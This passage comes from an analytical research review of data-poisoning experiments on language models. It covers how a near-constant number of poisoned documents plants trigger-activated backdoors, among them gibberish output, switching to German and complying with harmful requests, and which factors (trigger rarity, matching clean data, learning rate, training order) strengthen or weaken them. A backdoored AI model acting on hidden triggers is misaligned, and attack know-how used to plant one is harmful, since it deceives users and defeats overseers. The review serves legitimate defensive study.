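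A check on fourth powers of distance would expose these points, because fourth powers grow much faster than squares. Checking powers up to 2t reduces the pull from order √η to order η^(1 − 1/(2t)). For η = 0.0001 and t = 2, the pull falls from 0.01 to 0.001, ignoring a constant that grows with t. The running time also grows, as n to a power proportional to t. The tolerable noise rate still levels off well below one half. Li's limits apply to methods that evaluate the data by such averages, so a different kind of efficient algorithm might tolerate more.

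## Do large language models resist a fixed number of poisoned documents?

The guarantees for linear classifiers depend on assumptions about the clean data. Nobody has proved comparable guarantees for large language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in huge amounts of text, so the evidence on them comes from experiments. In the largest experiment, about 250 poisoned documents planted a simple backdoor in every model tested, regardless of how much clean text the model was trained on.

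### The same 250 documents at every size

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied data poisoning during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when a model reads text collected mostly from the web. The study was a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and others. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights) from scratch. Each model read about 20 tokens per parameter, so the larger models read far more clean text.

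The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of text. They used three random seeds for every combination, training 72 models in total.

The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues tested it by having each model continue 300 clean excerpts, with and without the trigger, and comparing the perplexity of the continuations. Gibberish has high perplexity, so a large increase with the trigger means the backdoor works. They treated an increase above 50 as a clear sign of success.

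The table shows the results for 250 documents. The gaps are approximate readings from the curves that Anthropic published.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share of tokens | Perplexity gap late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

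With 500 documents, the four curves nearly coincide. With 100, the attack failed at every size.

If the attacker had needed the same share of the training data at every model size, poisoning the largest model would have taken about 5,400 documents instead of 250. Earlier studies of pretraining had assumed that attackers control a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of the same average length.

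Souly and colleagues also continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, using a backdoor that switches the output from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model was trained on. Whether the model had already been trained on 35,000 or 142,000 batches of clean text made little difference. One backdoored model scored within one percentage point of the original on eight standard benchmarks, which do not contain the trigger.

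### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is a later, shorter stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues used it to give Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. In GPT-3.5-turbo, the German backdoor needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

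For Llama, they fitted the formula

success rate ≈ 0.86 · n^(−0.86^k),

where k is the number of poisoned examples and n, in this formula, is the size of the training set. Keeping the success rate the same means keeping 0.86^k · log n the same. If n rises from 1,000 to 100,000, log n grows by a factor of 5/3, so k has to rise by only three or four. If the attack needed a constant share, k would rise a hundredfold. The researchers caution that other formulas could fit the same data.

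However, the number of examples an attack needs can depend on the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. In GPT-3.5-turbo, the number fell from 90 to 20 when the learning rate was 16 times as high.

### How far the result extends

Souly and colleagues tested only simple backdoors and did not establish whether backdoors from pretraining survive realistic safety training. In a small test, they took models that had the German backdoor and fine-tuned them on examples of German questions answered in English. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 50 to 100 examples greatly weakened the backdoor, and 2,000 nearly removed it in Pythia.

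Anthropic says it is also unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as writing vulnerable code or bypassing safety guardrails, which earlier work found harder to induce than gibberish. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the largest model in the experiment is much smaller than frontier models, and that 250 documents might not be enough to teach a frontier model a complex policy for stealing data. There seems to be no published replication that pretrains a model with more than 13 billion parameters.

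### Where the share seems to matter

Other experiments report results by the share of poisoned data. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) attacked 22 models during preference learning, which trains a model on pairs of answers with one marked as better. One of their attacks makes the model mention a chosen brand or politician when a trigger appears. On three of the models, they varied the poisoned share from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of the frequency of mentions rose linearly with the share (a log-linear relationship).

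In Fu and colleagues' fit for Llama-3-8B and the brand Tesla, each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the frequency by about 4.2, so a share of 0.1% raises it only from about 0.06% to 0.07%. They conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model's behaviour, but this small increase suggests otherwise for this case.

We cannot tell from this experiment whether the share or the number of poisoned examples matters. The share varied within one dataset, so doubling it also doubled the number.

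The broad damage that Halder and colleagues measured in language models also grows with the share. They chose larger shares than backdoor studies use because they wanted to degrade the whole model. But each poisoned model was trained on as many tokens as its clean counterpart, so share and number again rise together for a given model and training length. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) provides more direct evidence. In its fine-tuning experiments, the percentage of poisoned examples, not their number, predicted a broad shift in a model's attitude.

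### Clean data that compete with the poison

These results may be compatible, because clean data can counteract poison only if they train the model to behave differently in the same situation. A rare trigger appears in almost no clean documents, so adding more of them does almost nothing to weaken the backdoor. A change in the model's general attitude, however, conflicts with every clean example that shows the old attitude.

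A small regression model makes this precise. Let w be the strength of the new behaviour when the trigger is present, from 0 to 1. Suppose k poisoned documents push w towards 1, and m clean documents that contain the trigger push it towards 0. A penalty with the weight of c documents also holds w near 0. The learner minimises

k(1 − w)² + m·w² + c·w²,

which gives w = k/(k + m + c). The behaviour reaches half strength when k = m + c. The total number of clean documents, n, matters only if m grows with it.

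The table shows how many poisoned documents this takes if c is 200, a value chosen only for illustration.

| Clean documents | Trigger in no clean document | Trigger in 1 of 100,000 | Every clean document conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 200 | 210 | 1,000,200 |
| 100 million | 200 | 1,200 | 100,000,200 |

The attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned documents in the first column and a fixed share in the last. In the middle column, the number is nearly fixed at first but becomes proportional to n once the trigger is common enough in the clean data. A trigger that looks rare in a small dataset might therefore meet substantial opposition from the clean data in a much larger one.

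### How well the account fits

The pretraining results fit the first column, and the shift in attitude in *Phantom Transfer* fits the last. *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* (Bowers, Ali and colleagues, 2026) found that a small, fixed number of poisoned examples was enough to backdoor fine-tuned safety classifiers at three training-set sizes. The number needed rose about eightfold when the training data also included correctly labelled near-misses of the trigger.

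Fu and colleagues' results on different triggers provide weaker support. Triggers that were out of place in their context generally worked better than ordinary phrases, perhaps because clean data contradict an ordinary phrase more often. But an unusual phrase may also be easier for a model to pick out, and Fu and colleagues did not count how often each trigger occurred in the clean data.

The fine-tuning experiments of Souly and colleagues test only part of the account. They matched each poisoned example with one refusal of a harmful request without the trigger. They then increased the clean data to as many as 100,000 examples by adding harmless instructions, which conflict with neither the trigger nor compliance with harmful requests. If the account is right, adding many more refusals without the trigger would not help either, but they did not test this.

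The regression model cannot explain the effect of training order, because it treats all the data as present at once. When Souly and colleagues mixed poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones, the backdoor survived. When they trained on the poisoned examples first and then on 100,000 clean ones, the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero, although the clean data did not contain the trigger. A backdoor learned early in pretraining may therefore fade even if no later clean document contains the trigger.

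The number of training steps that include poison also seems to matter. In the Pythia experiments, putting more poisoned samples in each batch increased the total number of poisoned samples the attack needed. The researchers suggest that a model has to take a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data to learn the behaviour. If so, the number of documents is partly a proxy for the number of such steps.

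### Clean data can make a backdoor stronger

Clean data without the trigger can help the attacker, which is a more serious problem for the simple account. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 5,000 poisoned examples associated with answering in German. On their own, these examples had no visible effect. When they added 100,000 clean examples of the same task without the trigger, the model answered in German 72% of the time when the trigger was present and never when it was absent. Training longer on the poisoned examples alone did not have this effect.

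With the training set size fixed at 30,000, the success rate was zero when the data were all clean or all poisoned, and it peaked at 59% when 30% were poisoned. In this setting, neither the number nor the share alone predicts success.

The type of clean data mattered. Replacing the matching clean examples with general instructions reduced the success rate to zero. Clarke and colleagues found a similar effect in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They tested whether a mark on an image could change the prediction for digits that had never been poisoned. Adding 9,000 clean images of the digits used for the poison raised the success rate from 10% to 61%, but adding 9,000 images of other digits lowered it to 6%.

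Their explanation is that the task and the trigger always appear together in the poisoned examples, so these examples don't determine which of the two the new behaviour belongs to. The model may associate the behaviour with the task, in which case the behaviour does not show up in ordinary conversation. Clean examples of the task without the behaviour rule this out, which leaves only the trigger. Clean data therefore strengthen the association with the trigger here, even though they still compete with the poison.

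In their regression model, the strength of the backdoor is

L = 1/(1 + c/k + c/(a + qn)),

where k is the number of poisoned examples and n the number of clean ones. The constants c and a measure how strongly the penalty resists associating the behaviour with the trigger and with the task, and q measures how closely the clean data match the poisoned task, from 0 to 1. The paper's illustrative values are a = 50 and c = 1,500. For k = 5,000, L is then 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 perfectly matching examples. With the same number of unrelated examples, it stays at 3%.

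As n grows with matching data, L approaches k/(k + c), the earlier formula with m = 0. So this model also predicts that, with plenty of clean data, the number of poisoned examples matters, not their share.

In the experiments, however, adding clean data did lower the attack's success rate once a batch contained fewer than one poisoned example on average. The attack by Souly and colleagues worked even though most of their pretraining batches presumably contained no poison, so this limit may depend on the backdoor or the training method. Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining, and their model does not explain why a large enough number of poisoned examples can work without clean data.

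They also cite an earlier attack on preference data that could not plant a universal backdoor with less than about 5% poison. If an experiment uses only one dataset size, it cannot distinguish a minimum share of poisoned examples from a minimum number. The 5% result therefore may not contradict the idea that clean data cannot dilute a triggered backdoor, though it seems to.

### Do larger models simply learn faster?

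The fixed number may have another explanation. Larger models can learn from fewer examples, so fewer poisoned documents might be enough to affect them, while more clean text dilutes the poison and might raise the number needed. Model size and clean text grew together in the main pretraining experiment, so the two effects could have cancelled out.

Differences in model size cannot fully explain this result, because the required number of poisoned examples also stayed nearly constant among models of the same size. In the fine-tuning experiments, the clean data for one model increased a hundredfold. In pretraining, the 600-million-parameter model was trained on half, one or two times the usual amount of text. Anthropic's curves show the backdoor appearing after about 150 to 250 poisoned documents in all three cases. If the required number were proportional to the amount of clean text, it would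 have quadrupled between the smallest and largest amounts.

A weaker effect could go unnoticed over a fourfold range, though. If the required number of poisoned documents grew with the fourth root of the amount of clean text, it would rise by a factor of only 1.4 over this range, which is hard to detect with so much variation. Between the smallest and largest models, it would rise by a factor of about 2.2, but faster learning could offset that increase.

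Larger models do seem somewhat more resistant. In the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, the backdoor started to appear after only about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, despite the larger amount of clean text. But Fu and colleagues found no consistent effect of size in preference learning, as larger Qwen-2.5 models were more vulnerable and larger Yi-1.5 models were less so.

To separate the explanations, an experiment would have to vary model size and clean data independently and include clean documents in which the trigger appears but nothing unusual follows. The two accounts predict different changes in the number of poisoned documents needed:

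| Change | If only competing clean data matter | If faster learning offsets dilution |
|---|---|---|
| More clean text without the trigger, same model | No change | Rises |
| More clean text with the trigger, same model | Rises in proportion once it outweighs the penalty | Rises about as much as for other clean text |
| Larger model, same text | No change | Falls |

Both mechanisms may operate, and if so the experiment would show how much each contributes. A parallel experiment on a broad change in attitude would need to vary the share and the number of poisoned documents separately. Starting with fine-tuning would take the least compute, but given the order effects, the results might not carry over to pretraining.

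### Why these results do not test a 1/d law

A 1/d law would also be consistent with a fixed number of poisoned documents if d grew in proportion to the training data, as the number of parameters did in the main pretraining experiment. But if d were the number of parameters and n the number of training tokens, n/d would be only 20 tokens at every model size, whereas 250 poisoned documents contain 420,000 tokens. For n/d to equal 420,000, the effective d would have to be about 29,000 for the smallest model and 620,000 for the largest.

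These figures show only what the law would require. None of the backdoor experiments estimates an effective d or the number of clean examples that the Lethal Dose Conjecture uses instead. Halder and colleagues' ratio of parameters to data concerns average damage, not the number of points needed to change one answer.

The experiments with a fixed model size don't refute the law either. The number of poisoned examples needed barely rose with the amount of clean data, although n/d should have risen if d is a property of the model. But the lower bounds behind the law concern test inputs drawn from the clean distribution, and an input with a rare trigger falls outside that setting. A direct test would try to change a model's answer to one ordinary question while varying how many clean documents support the right answer, and none of these studies does that.
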